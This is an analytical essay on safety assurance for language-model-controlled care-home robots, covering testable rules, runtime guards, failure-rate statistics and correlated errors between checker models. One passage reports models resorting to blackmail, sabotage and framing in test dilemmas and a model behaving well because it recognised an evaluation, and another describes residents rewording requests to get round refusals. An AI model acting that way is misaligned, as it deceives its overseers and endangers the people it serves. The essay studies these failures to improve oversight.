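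Analysts number every item, so an inspector can trace the rule back through the constraint and the hazard to the scald. Care staff who want to delete a rule because it causes annoying refusals can first use the numbers to check what it was preventing.

### Where the wording breaks the chain

A tester needs to turn the rule into situations that each have a correct answer. If a man is asleep, the robot should keep the cup. If a woman has a slight tremor, two nurses may disagree about what the robot should do, and then the tester cannot mark its action as a pass or a failure.

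The phrase "may be unable" could apply to anyone, since anyone can drop a cup. "Hot" has no specified temperature. It is also unclear whether "hand" covers balancing the cup on the arm of her chair. A model has to interpret these terms itself, and the model that replaces it may interpret them differently.

Engineers leave gaps in their rules too, but they mark them. One sample constraint in the *STPA Handbook* requires an aircraft to slow down within "TBD seconds" of landing, where TBD means "to be determined", so readers can see that a number is missing. The hot-drink rule also lacks a number, but readers are unlikely to notice because it reads like a finished sentence.

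A version that a tester could use might say that the robot may release a drink above 50 °C only if:

- a nurse has cleared the resident for hot drinks within the past seven days;
- the resident has answered the robot within the past ten seconds;
- the gripper's force sensor shows that the resident has carried the cup's weight for one full second.

Otherwise, the robot puts the cup on a side table out of reach and calls a care assistant. The figures are illustrative, and nurses and burns specialists would have to set the real ones.

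| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Tea at 60 °C, clearance from yesterday, an answer, full weight for one second | Release the cup |
| The same, but with clearance from eight days ago | Side table and call |
| The same as the first test, but she lets go after half a second | Side table and call |
| Tea at 45 °C, resident asleep | This rule allows release |

Including temperature, the rule has four true-or-false conditions, which make 16 combinations. Nine allow release and seven forbid it, and a tester can try them all. The last test also exposes a gap, because the rule allows the robot to let go of a cup of warm tea above a sleeping man. The maker can add a rule against that and trace it to a separate hazard.

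The rewritten rule has drawbacks. It moves much of the judgement from the model to a nurse, who may have last seen the resident six days ago. It makes residents with steady hands wait if nobody has cleared them. A capable model applying the original rule might also keep the tea from a woman who has just begun to slur her words, but none of the new conditions covers slurred speech.

A maker could keep both versions of the rule. The testable one would set the limit, and the vague one could only make the robot more cautious before a handover begins. The maker would base the safety case on the testable rule alone, without relying on any benefit from the vague one.

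### Rules that run as code

While a robot is working, ordinary software can check predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false. *SafeMind* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutes in Beijing, sorts safety constraints into three kinds. A factual constraint, such as "the cup is upright", must hold at every step. A causal constraint requires one action before another, such as speaking to a resident before opening the gripper. A temporal constraint sets a time window, such as the ten seconds after the resident answers.

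The hard part is translating ordinary language into predicates. The SafeMind team considered it infeasible to do this reliably for open-ended instructions, so they used GPT-4 to judge whether a robot's planned actions met constraints written in plain language.

The team's results still support explicit rules. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, acted safely in 89.7% of tasks whose instructions stated the constraint, but in only 10.3% of tasks with a dangerous instruction and 19.1% of tasks with a danger in the surroundings. The tasks differed in other ways, so the wording does not explain the whole gap, and newer models probably do better. Time limits caused the most trouble across all the robot planners in the study.

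A planner that looked up written safety knowledge and checked its work at three stages had an average safety rate of 71.9%, compared with 47.4% for the best of five other designs. Its safety knowledge came from 300 tasks in the same benchmark, which gave it some advantage over the others.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) attempts the translation into logic. Its system, SafeGate, uses a language model to look for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards at the level of the task, the surroundings and the person served. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template that the researchers wrote using ideas from ISO 13482. Fixed logic, rather than the model, authorises the command, rejects it, or defers it until a person supplies missing information.

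For an authorised command, the templates provide a "contract" of conditions. Some must hold throughout the task (on the tea round, perhaps "the cup is upright"), some must hold before a particular action ("the resident has answered"), and some stop the robot immediately ("a child is between the robot and the chair"). Software checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves, and a monitor continues checking during the task.

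In a test with 230 written tasks, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. Two earlier systems that check commands against constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. But SafeGate deferred only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, when it should have asked for more information. GPT-4o on its own deferred 91.3% of them, but also nearly half of the safe commands. This weakness in SafeGate matters in the lounge, where "take this to the lady by the window" is ambiguous if the robot has no information about her.

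SafeGate also blocked all 30 tasks in a household simulation. Since all 30 were hazardous, a robot that refused everything would have scored the same. Obi and colleagues describe what happened in the trials on a real robot but give no rates.

SafeGate authorises a command by default if the language model reports no hazards and no critical gaps in its information. This is a more basic problem, because SafeGate will authorise a dangerous command if the model misses the hazard, even if every later step works. The rewritten tea rule has the opposite default: the robot keeps hold of a hot cup unless it has evidence that it can let go. A maker can write such a rule for an action it anticipates, but not for every action a resident might request.

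### Checks written by a model

*RoboSafe* (2025) relies more on the model. Before each action, a vision-language model compares the scene with stored examples of danger and writes predicates, which run as Python code. One predicate checks whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. Others check sequences of actions, such as whether the robot turns off a stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot breaks a sequence rule, RoboSafe inserts the missing step into the plan.

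In tests in AI2-THOR, a simulated home, three robot planners based on GPT-4o carried out an average of 84.11% of hazardous instructions without a guard and 4.78% with RoboSafe. They still completed 89% of harmless tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 96% without it.

AgentSpec, a guard with hand-written rules, let the planners complete 91% of harmless tasks but also about 66% of hazardous ones. This supports Google DeepMind's argument that people cannot write enough rules to cover the long tail of rare hazards, though RoboSafe started with eight examples from the same benchmark. On longer tasks where the order or timing of actions created the danger, RoboSafe only raised the share of safe plans from 10% to 36.67%. The physical tests were two demonstrations with one robot arm.

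RoboSafe adds new predicates to its memory if they run without errors. This check catches broken code but not code that misinterprets a rule. For example, a predicate that tests whether tea is hot by detecting steam can run without errors and still give the wrong answer when a lid hides the steam.

### A distance formula from a safety standard

A maker can avoid some of these problems by using the language model only during design. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, had a language model read ISO 13849-1 and extract the quantities for a safety condition, which engineers are meant to verify. A fixed formula then runs on the robot:

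d ≥ vT + 1.5b

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, v is the highest speed at which they approach each other, T is the time needed to detect the person and reach a decision, and b is the robot's braking distance. The factor of 1.5 is the researchers' example of a cautious margin.

Over 10,000 cycles in three workplace scenes, T never exceeded 57.66 milliseconds. This is the kind of worst-case figure that functional-safety engineers want.

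The formula itself is less reassuring, because it requires much less distance than the calculation based on ISO 10218-2. In the earlier example, the person and the arm approach each other at 2.1 metres a second, and the arm's braking distance is 0.075 metres. The formula requires about 0.23 metres, while the ISO-based calculation, with the same reaction time, gives about 0.68 metres before any further allowances. The formula leaves out the 0.48 metres that the person walks during the 0.3 seconds of braking, and its 1.5 margin makes up for only about 0.04 metres of that.

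An installer could set a longer distance by hand. But software would enforce the short distance as reliably as a longer one, and a reviewer who looked only at the code would find nothing wrong. ISO 13849-1 is also an odd source for a distance rule, because it covers the reliability of control systems.

Tests of the distance check measured its speed but not how often the camera missed a person. Huang and colleagues also tested functions for recognising out-of-place objects and dangerous behaviour, using a separate workstation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these functions averaged 0.68 and 0.75. The researchers present their system as a path towards PL d and do not claim full certification.

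### What the logic guarantees

An engineer can prove in advance that correctly written software will never release the cup when the robot's data show tea at 60 °C and no answer from the resident. The proof does not show that the data are true, that the predicates match what the nurses meant, or that anyone has written a rule for the danger the robot faces. SafeGate uses a model to find the hazards, RoboSafe uses one to write the checks as well, and even Huang and colleagues' fixed formula depends on a model that detects people in camera images.

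*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to recognise a hazard in a picture. Its guard uses small models instead of logic to judge whether an action is risky. The researchers trained these models on 15,100 pairs, each made up of a generated image and a proposed action. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip first is not.

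On 329 photographs of real places, the larger of their two models judged 54.3% of cases correctly. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.4%. Guessing would score about half, and people scored 85.6% on a sample of the same cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were mostly false alarms, and it called 83.3% of the harmless cases risky.

The photographs test a model's judgement as well as its perception, and models released since then may do better. But even a better model cannot detect what the camera does not show, such as a lit stove outside the picture, a limit that Choi and colleagues acknowledge. A guard also has to identify the right danger. Planners chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when the guard named both the type of risk and its source correctly, but only 28.4% of the time when it got both wrong.

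Logic therefore helps most when instruments or people can supply the facts. In the rewritten tea rule, a thermometer measures the drink, a force sensor measures the grip and a nurse signs the list. Only the resident's answer needs a model to interpret it, and that model might mistake a voice on the television for the resident's.

### Keeping the list open

Hazard logs, numbered links from hazards to rules and tests, and stated limits of use work for a robot with a constitution. They would improve most constitutions, because the writers would have to say what each rule is for and how to tell whether the robot had broken it. But a maker cannot claim that the list of hazards is complete when the robot's tasks are open-ended. Generating rules from injury reports makes the list longer but does not show that it is complete.

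STPA does not solve this either. A team might agree on nearly all the states it wants to avoid, but the possible causes multiply with every new thing the robot can do. *RL-STPA* (2026) points out that STPA's steps correspond clearly to engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks. An analyst can read a conventional controller's logic to find out when it will open the gripper, but a network's weights do not list those conditions.

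Obi and colleagues accept that no library of templates written by people can cover every hazard in a home. When SafeGate finds a hazard without a template, it stops the command and asks the user to create one. At teatime, that user would be a care assistant busy serving tea. It would be safer for the robot to put the cup down, record the case and leave the new template to the manufacturer's safety team.

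The team might use a language model to help extend the list, but this can introduce new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds, among other hazards, a constitution that changes between runs, unlogged calls to the model, and a tampered description that steers the analysis. Each entry in the hazard log should therefore record which model and version of the constitution produced it.

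With those records, a maker could truthfully say that it has analysed the serving of drinks in one lounge and tested a rule for every hazard it found. Software outside the model would then have to refuse all other tasks. If the model enforced that limit itself, a resident might persuade it to do something nobody had analysed, such as fetching the secateurs.

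## Can a failure rate be shown for rules that a model interprets?

A maker that has traced every rule to a hazard and confined the robot to serving drinks in one lounge still has to show how often the rules fail. Functional-safety engineers express this as a SIL or PL, while developers of robot models publish benchmark scores, such as the percentage of dangerous requests a model refuses. A score close to 100% may still mean too many failures per hour for a high safety level.

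### From a score to an hourly rate

Suppose a rule layer misses 0.5% of risky requests, far fewer than the leading models of 2025 missed in the ASIMOV tests. Its chance of failure per demand is 0.005, which falls in the SIL 2 band for safeguards that have to act about once a year at most. If the robot receives ten risky requests an hour, the layer misses 0.05 an hour, or more than one a day. For frequent demands, SIL 2 allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, so the layer's failure rate is 50,000 times that limit.

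The hot-drink rule alone has twelve demands a day, or one every two hours. At the same miss rate, it would let through about 22 unsafe cups a year, 2,500 times the ceiling. To meet the ceiling, it could miss no more than one demand in 500,000.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give a formula for the chance of at least one failure within a time t. With K demands per hour and a chance p of failing on each, it is:

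1 − e^(−Kpt)

For the robot with ten risky requests an hour, this comes to 33% over an eight-hour shift and 70% over a full day.

The conversion works only if the percentage is calculated over risky requests alone. For example, if 100 of the 1,000 requests in a test are risky, a layer that wrongly allows five of them and makes no other errors is 99.5% accurate, but it allows 5% of the risky requests.

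Many of the rule layer's misses would hurt nobody because other safeguards would catch them. If the layer approves a route that takes the arm too close to a resident, the certified stop acts. If it approves a scalding cup, a temperature limit in the gripper can block it. This is why Google DeepMind's Swiss-cheese picture includes slices for physical and operational safety. But only the rule layer can stop the robot from giving a peanut biscuit to a resident with an allergy.

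Suppose the other layers catch nine in ten of the rule layer's misses, and one in ten of the rest injures someone. The robot with ten risky requests an hour would then injure about four people a year, or 0.0005 an hour, which is still 500 times the SIL 2 figure. Even this comparison makes the rule layer look better than it is, because the SIL ceiling applies to failures of the safety function, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A maker can cite the other layers to argue that the function needs a lower SIL, but it cannot then also leave out the misses those layers catch when measuring the function's failure rate.

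### What a test without failures shows

If a layer's true miss rate is x, its chance of passing n independent trials without a miss is (1 − x)ⁿ, the expression from which Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, begin their analysis. After a clean run of n trials, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of x that would have produced such a run only 5% of the time:

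(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05, so x ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a miss | Time to collect them at twelve a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one miss in 10 | 30 | 2.5 days |
| Fewer than one miss in 100 | 300 | 25 days |
| Fewer than one miss in 200 (0.5%) | 600 | 50 days |
| Fewer than one miss in 500,000 (10⁻⁶ an hour) | 1.5 million | 342 years |

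Counting in hours gives the same answer for the last row. To show fewer than 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, one robot has to run for 3 million hours without a failure, which is about 342 years of continuous operation.

A test with one miss needs about 470 trials, instead of 300, to support a claim of fewer than one miss in 100.

Most robot benchmarks are too small to support even the modest claims. The ASIMOV-2.0 tests by Jindal and colleagues contain 319 written scenes and 164 pictures with physical rules. A perfect score would show an error rate below about 0.9% on the scenes and below about 1.8% on the pictures. Neither test could establish the 0.5% rate assumed above.

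A maker who wants only partial credit needs far fewer trials. Chemical plants may claim a risk reduction factor of ten for an ordinary control system, which corresponds to the first row of the table. Any maker can afford the thirty trials without a failure that this row requires.

### The limits set out in 1993

In a 1993 paper written with aircraft in mind, Butler and Finelli used a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in about ten billion hours on average. Waiting for a single failure in testing would take more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They concluded that nobody could measure such reliability by testing.

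Butler and Finelli's target was far stricter than SIL 2. They use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and describe rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ as moderate. Their argument is therefore weaker against a claim of SIL 2 than against a claim of SIL 3 or 4.

They also found an exception that fits the hot-drink rule. A system needs far less testing if it rarely makes decisions and engineers can test it much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to even the aircraft target would take only 1.32 years. If a simulated handover took ten seconds of computing, running 1.5 million of them would take one computer 174 days, or a hundred computers less than two days.

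Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing the answer. A nurse who judged one simulated handover a minute would need 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. The maker could use a model to judge the handovers, but would then need evidence about that model's mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a system that has worked perfectly so far is likely to continue. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a system with t₀ hours of failure-free operation will last another t hours is:

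t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a run without failures, the chance of a second run of the same length without a failure is only 50%. If the formula is applied to handovers instead of hours, a robot that has completed 300 handovers without a failure has a 6% chance of completing the next year's 4,380 without one. Littlewood and Strigini show that to expect a million failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test, an assessor essentially has to expect them before the test starts.

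### What earlier confidence can add

Assessors usually have some opinion of a system's reliability before testing, based on how the developers worked and how similar systems performed. Bayesian statistics combines this opinion with the test results. But a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for all of those, so assessors have to invent some. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on these invented probabilities.

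The paper's remedy is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, and then calculates the least favourable conclusion that is consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the rule layer meets a goal of one miss in 1,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100. In the worst case, a good layer only just meets the goal and a bad layer only just exceeds the limit. With g for the goal, b for the limit and n for the number of clean trials:

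odds after testing = odds before testing × ((1 − g) / (1 − b))ⁿ

The odds have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1, which takes 83 trials instead of the 300 in the table. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 325, slightly more than the standard calculation requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports the same effect for self-driving cars, where high initial confidence could reduce the necessary road testing to a feasible amount.

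It is hard to see how a developer could justify 90% confidence in a new foundation model. According to the same work, engineers probably cannot use data from earlier versions of a learned component, because they cannot explain how the versions' behavior differs. Even if they could use it, the data would not help much. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last five models had all met the goal could therefore justify about 86% confidence that the next would too, and the tester would need 127 clean trials.

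Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who suspects that the trials are not independent. Unless the assessor starts with enough confidence in the system, good results will eventually reduce that confidence, because a long run without failures may just mean that the trials resembled one another. In some cases, a run with a few failures gives more confidence than a perfect one.

### Trials that resemble the lounge

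The 3/n rule requires independent trials drawn from the same mix of situations as actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and they knew of no way to predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A rule layer tested with actors in a laboratory might behave differently among residents who mumble, doze and hide their hands under blankets.

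Benchmarks are not designed to match how often situations occur in life. Jindal and colleagues adjusted the proportions of injury types in their hospital data, so common injuries appear less often than they do in life. They also removed items on which the human raters disagreed. Both choices are sensible in a test for comparing models, because rare dangers are still covered and every question has a clear answer. But removing disputed items excludes cases like the resident with a slight tremor, about whom two nurses might disagree.

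Trials with similar prompts may also not be independent, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate. A tester might write 30 scenes and reword each one ten times to get 300 trials. If the model always treats the ten versions alike, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 10% instead of 1%. If the results within a scene have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics gives the equivalent of about 55 trials and an upper bound of 5.5%. Running one scene a hundred times, as researchers did with the toddler and the knife, gives a good estimate for that scene but very little information about others.

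Failures also cluster in actual use. Salako and Zhao give the example of a car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. In the lounge, low winter sun through a window might hide the residents' faces from the camera for half an hour at teatime. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case chance that software will handle its next demands correctly. They cite earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected such estimates.

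The model's errors are systematic, but statistics can still describe them. Butler and Finelli argue that software is either right or wrong for a given input, but inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures look random from outside. A failure rate is therefore meaningful for a population of situations, though not for a resident whose tremor the model never recognises.

People also reword requests that have been refused. A resident who wants her tea may say that it is for her daughter, or that the nurse has approved it. If each new wording had an independent 0.5% chance of success, five attempts would raise the chance to about 2.5%. But the attempts are not independent, because she will remember the wording that worked and use it again. In Google DeepMind's benchmark of manipulation, roughly one attempt in six succeeded against Gemini Robotics ER 2. Most residents would not attack the robot deliberately,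 as the benchmark did, but the result shows how much the miss rate can depend on who is asking.

Finally, someone has to establish which decision was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. When it intervenes, the planned movement never happens, so a safe outcome does not prove that the intervention was necessary. Researchers have to reconstruct what would have happened, usually by simulation. Likewise, when the care-home robot withholds a cup, nobody finds out whether the resident would have dropped it. A decision to hand over the cup may also have been wrong even if nothing spills.

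The conclusion also depends on the quality of the records. In one of Salako and Muhammad's scenarios, a monitor makes a single mistake after a long run without any. An assessor whose log says only "failure" can regain confidence after enough further successes. An assessor who knows whether the mistake was a false alarm or a missed danger, but has no evidence of how often a good monitor makes each kind, may never regain it. In the worst case, a good monitor would practically never make that kind of mistake, so the mistake shows that this monitor is bad. The first assessor is more optimistic only because the log leaves out information. A care home's log should at least separate dangerous handovers from needless refusals.

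### Whether trained rules hold in new situations

A tester can sample only a few hundred or a few thousand situations, so showing a failure rate depends largely on whether a model that follows a rule in those situations will follow it in others. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's text-based experiments on rules trained into a model rather than placed in its prompt.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%.

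Despite those low rates, training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

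A robot supplier could make the same mistake by training its model on scenes like those in an ASIMOV test. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model to follow physical rules. It did well on their own test of such rules, but it might improve less in the lounge.

Other methods transferred better. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. This worked as well as the direct training but used about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories did not focus on blackmail, so the model had applied something general to a new situation. A safety function that failed in 19% of cases would still be useless, though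 these dilemmas were built to provoke failure and newer models do better.

The text a model trains on first can also change what it learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first trained on different descriptions of good behaviour. Two suppliers could therefore use the same examples of safe tea-serving and produce robots that behave differently in situations the examples do not cover.

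Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is also concerned that a model's answers and written reasoning are becoming weaker evidence, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their thinking. An inspector who reads the robot's explanation for withholding a cup may therefore learn less about the actual cause than the explanation suggests.

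A model may behave differently because it recognises a test. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations because it had detected that it was being evaluated. A simulated lounge with an obviously artificial resident could produce the same effect. If the robot then completed every trial without a failure, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on the failure rate that is too low for real use.

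There is less evidence from robots. The ASIMOV scores from 2025 are out of date because developers have since replaced the models. Google DeepMind's comparative claims for Gemini Robotics ER 2 don't include a miss rate that an engineer could convert into a failure rate. In the household study with the cat and the microwave, ten of the twelve models missed at least 30% of dangerous instructions, which is at least 60 times the 0.5% miss rate assumed at the start.

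### Fleets, simulators and incident reports

Supporters of learned rules can reply that robots produce data much faster than aircraft did in 1993. A fleet of 1,000 care-home robots working around the clock would accumulate 3 million hours in 125 days. If each robot faced twelve demands a day, the fleet would also complete the 1.5 million trials in the last row of the table in that time. Considering only the amount of data, this is a good answer, since a large company could collect enough to show a SIL 2 rate.

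The fleet would have to be in use before the evidence existed, so the first residents would bear the risk. A staged release reduces that risk. Salako and Muhammad describe a method for self-driving cars in which the operator limits early use and extends it as the cars build up a record of safe operation. A care home might begin with lukewarm water and a care assistant beside the robot.

The run without failures also has to come from one version of the model. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 only 103 days after Gemini Robotics 2, so a fleet that updated promptly would have switched models before completing the 125 days.

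Ordinary incident reports would leave out most of the failures. If one unsafe handover in 100 ends in a spill, staff will report the spill and probably not the other 99. A fleet with a true miss rate of 0.5% would make 60 unsafe handovers a day and produce about four reports a week. Those reports are a useful measure of harm, which is what residents care about. But an engineer who used them to count misses would underestimate the miss rate a hundredfold, and in a home with frailer residents, many more of the misses might end in burns.

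Incidents also help the maker correct mistakes, with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The common faults show up early, leaving the rare ones still to be found. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so each amendment to a constitution needs its own period of failure-free use before anyone can trust the amended text as much as the old one.

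Simulation avoids the danger to residents and can supply almost any number of trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their argument after twenty years and accepted that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. That leaves doubt about whether the simulated conditions are right and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. For a valve controller, engineers can check both against physics. For the hot-drink rule, the simulator has to reproduce how a woman with Parkinson's disease reaches for a cup, and the marking program has to judge whether she can hold it. A marking program that could do this reliably could be installed in the robot to make the same judgment.

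Makers could fairly object that certified software does not have to pass such tests. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what reliability anyone could claim for software built with the methods recommended for a given SIL. But assessors of a rule layer have no precise specification or readable code to review, so they have to rely almost entirely on test results.

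Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit beyond which testing fails depends on the system, the claim and the confidence required, and they deny ever having proposed a single number. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

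A maker could support a modest claim about the failure rate of a narrow rule in one care home. To show that the robot misses fewer than one unsafe handover in ten for each of the three vulnerable residents, the maker needs 30 trials without a miss with each of them. At four drinks a day each, that takes about eight days. The trials would use harmless drinks and different chairs and lighting, and a nurse would judge every decision. They would still be less independent than coin tosses, so a cautious maker would run more than 30. If a fourth vulnerable resident moves in, the maker has to run a new set of trials with her, because the robot has no record with her.

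## Is a second model an independent safeguard, and can the robot stop safely?

A robot maker that cannot show a low enough miss rate for one model might add a second model to check the first. Suppose each model misses one unsafe handover in 200. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one unsafe handover in 40,000. Functional-safety engineers duplicate relays and sensors for the same reason, but they also allow for causes that could make both copies fail together.

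### Two channels and a shared cause

An emergency stop often has two channels, which are separate paths from the button to the power supply. Each ends in a contactor, a heavy switch that can cut the power on its own. If one contactor sticks, the other still stops the machine.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers determine the PL of such a design under ISO 13849-1. They consider its architecture, how long its parts last before they fail dangerously, its resistance to common-cause failures, and its diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects itself. In a Siemens emergency stop that the paper uses as a reference, the controller detects faults by checking for differences between the signals from the two channels, and the diagnostic coverage is at least 99%.

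Comparing signals does not detect a fault if both channels fail in the same way at the same time, for example because water leaked into the cabinet. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires two-channel designs to score at least 65 points on a checklist of protections against common-cause failures. Calculations under IEC 62061 use a beta factor, the share of failures that affect both channels. The Siemens example assumes 10%, which Ding and colleagues call conservative.

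The relay in the care-home robot's battery cut-out shows how much a shared cause matters. With a test once a year, one relay has a 0.0044 chance of being broken at a random moment. With λ for the failure rate, T for the time between tests and β for the beta factor, the chance that two such relays are both broken is roughly:

βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)²/3

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. If the relays had no shared cause of failure, the second relay would reduce the chance to about 0.000026, a 170-fold improvement. With a beta factor of 10%, the chance is about 0.00046, less than a tenfold improvement. Almost all of that comes from the first term, so a third relay would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too.

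Engineers devised the beta factor for hardware, so it is only an analogy for models. But similar arithmetic shows what the care home could expect from two models that each miss 0.5% of the hot-drink rule's 4,380 demands a year:

| Share of misses in common | Chance that both miss a handover | Unsafe cups a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 40,000 | 0.1 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,900 | 2.3 |
| 39% | about 1 in 510 | 8.6 |
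| All (no better than one model) | 1 in 200 | 22 |

### How often models fail together

The 39% in the table comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine language models judged 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. When errors are rare, that means the second model repeats about 39% of the first one's misses. The nine judges together were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

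*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. In an extreme case, when a Llama model that reads images and a related text-only model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A robot maker might easily choose such a pair, using the first to plan from camera images and the second to check the plan as text. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so replacing both models with better ones could reduce their errors but increase the proportion they share.

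Buying the models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently either. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise rate, but Chen also proves that figures for pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails. If a robot has three or more checkers and any of them can veto a handover, the resident gets the dangerous cup only when all of them are wrong, so figures for pairs are not enough to calculate that risk.

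A maker can gain a modest benefit by choosing models that work differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how well their answers compress together. Models whose answers had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. When answering by majority vote, groups of five models chosen for this kind of difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. That is far less than the 200-fold reduction that two independent models would bring to the tea round.

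These studies used text questions, so two models watching a resident reach for a cup might share more or fewer misses than the studies found. The maker can measure this by giving both models the same trials. If the first model misses one unsafe request in 200, the maker would need about 6,000 unsafe requests to collect 30 misses and see how many the second model catches.

The second model also adds refusals. Of the 160 drinks the robot serves each day, 148 are for residents who can hold them. If each model wrongly refuses 5% of these, one model causes about seven needless refusals a day, and two can cause up to 15. The total is higher when the models have fewer mistakes in common, because they refuse different safe handovers.

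### The safety brain

Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a guarded and physically independent part of the robot with its own constitution. It sits between the main model and the low-level controller. When the main model or a remote operator issues a command, the safety brain checks whether the command violates the constitution and, if so, stops it from reaching the motors. It checks the robot's replies to people in the same way.

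The researchers implemented only the checks by a second model. They state that the rest of the framework is "not implemented in this work" and leave the secure design to future research.

They tested those checks on seven driving situations, including a collision with a pedestrian, a plunge from a bridge and a missed stop sign. Each situation came with three images and an unsafe command that a model had produced in an earlier study. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the command. In some configurations, it was also told to reason before answering or reminded that the situation was real.

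| Constitution | Reasoning first | Reminder | Unsafe commands caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 5 of 7 |
| None | Yes | No | 6 of 7 |
| None | Yes | Yes | 7 of 7 |
| Asimov's laws | Yes | Yes | 5 of 7 |
| Asimov's laws, amended five times | Yes | Yes | 7 of 7 |
| 12 generated rules | Yes | Yes | 7 of 7 |
| The same 12 rules, amended ten times | Yes | Yes | 5 of 7 |
| 24 generated rules, amended twice | No | No | 7 of 7 |

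Eight of the 18 configurations caught all seven commands. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a second check can catch problems even without a constitution. The third row supports this conclusion and gives little reason to think the rules were necessary.

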